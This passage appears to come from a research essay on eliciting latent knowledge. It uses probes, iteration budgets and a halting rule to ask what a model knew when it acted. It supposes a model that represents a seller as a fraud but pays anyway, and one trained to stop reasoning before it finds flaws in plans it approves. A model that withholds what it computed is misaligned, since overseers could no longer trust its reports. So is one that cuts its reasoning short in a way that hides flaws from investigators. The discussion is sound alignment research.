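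**Answers the model computed but did not use.** At 16 iterations, the invented model pays £401 although the probe still ranks 391 first. The right product was available within the budget, so we can't determine what guided the payment from the budget alone. The readout also has to pick out information that affected the action. An experimenter can test for this by changing the part of the state that the probe reads and checking whether the payment changes, much as Massoli and colleagues tested their models' intermediate results. If the payment stays at £401 whatever the experimenter puts there, the 391 was present but didn't affect the payment.

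Idle information, which doesn't affect what a model does, can still matter for honesty. Suppose a model represents that the seller of the chairs is a fraud but sends the money anyway, and changing this representation makes no difference to the payment. The representation then doesn't explain the payment, but if someone asks the model whether the seller is honest, we would want it to report what it has worked out. For eliciting latent knowledge, the budget is the thinking time the model used before it replied, and the readout should cover everything it computed in that time, including what it didn't use.

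A model may fail to give an answer that it could have reached with more iterations. If the operator allows only 2 iterations, a model that needs 4 to work out the product gives the wrong answer, £381. To explain the payment, we can say that the model did not know the product. But it would be reckless to rely on that when predicting what the same weights could do next month, because an operator might allow more iterations by then. The prediction should assume the largest number of iterations that anybody is likely to allow. Greenblatt's worry about a "dial" for Astra's depth concerns these answers that the model could reach with more iterations.

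The decision to stop thinking may need an explanation too. Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated logical sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at first. He can accept, refuse or think for longer, and Elga and Rayo evaluate each option by its expected benefit. He works through the sentence one part at a time, finds that it can't be true and declines. If he had accepted at once, he would not have known that the bet was hopeless, but we could still ask whether he should have thought first.

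Training a halting rule with a ponder cost sets a similar trade-off. Suppose training rewarded a model for quickly approving profitable plans, and the model learned to stop before it reached their flaws. Investigators who examined everything it computed before approving a flawed plan would find no trace of the flaw, and they would correctly conclude that the model did not know about it when it acted. To find out what went wrong, they would have to run the model past its usual stopping point and then look at what training had rewarded.
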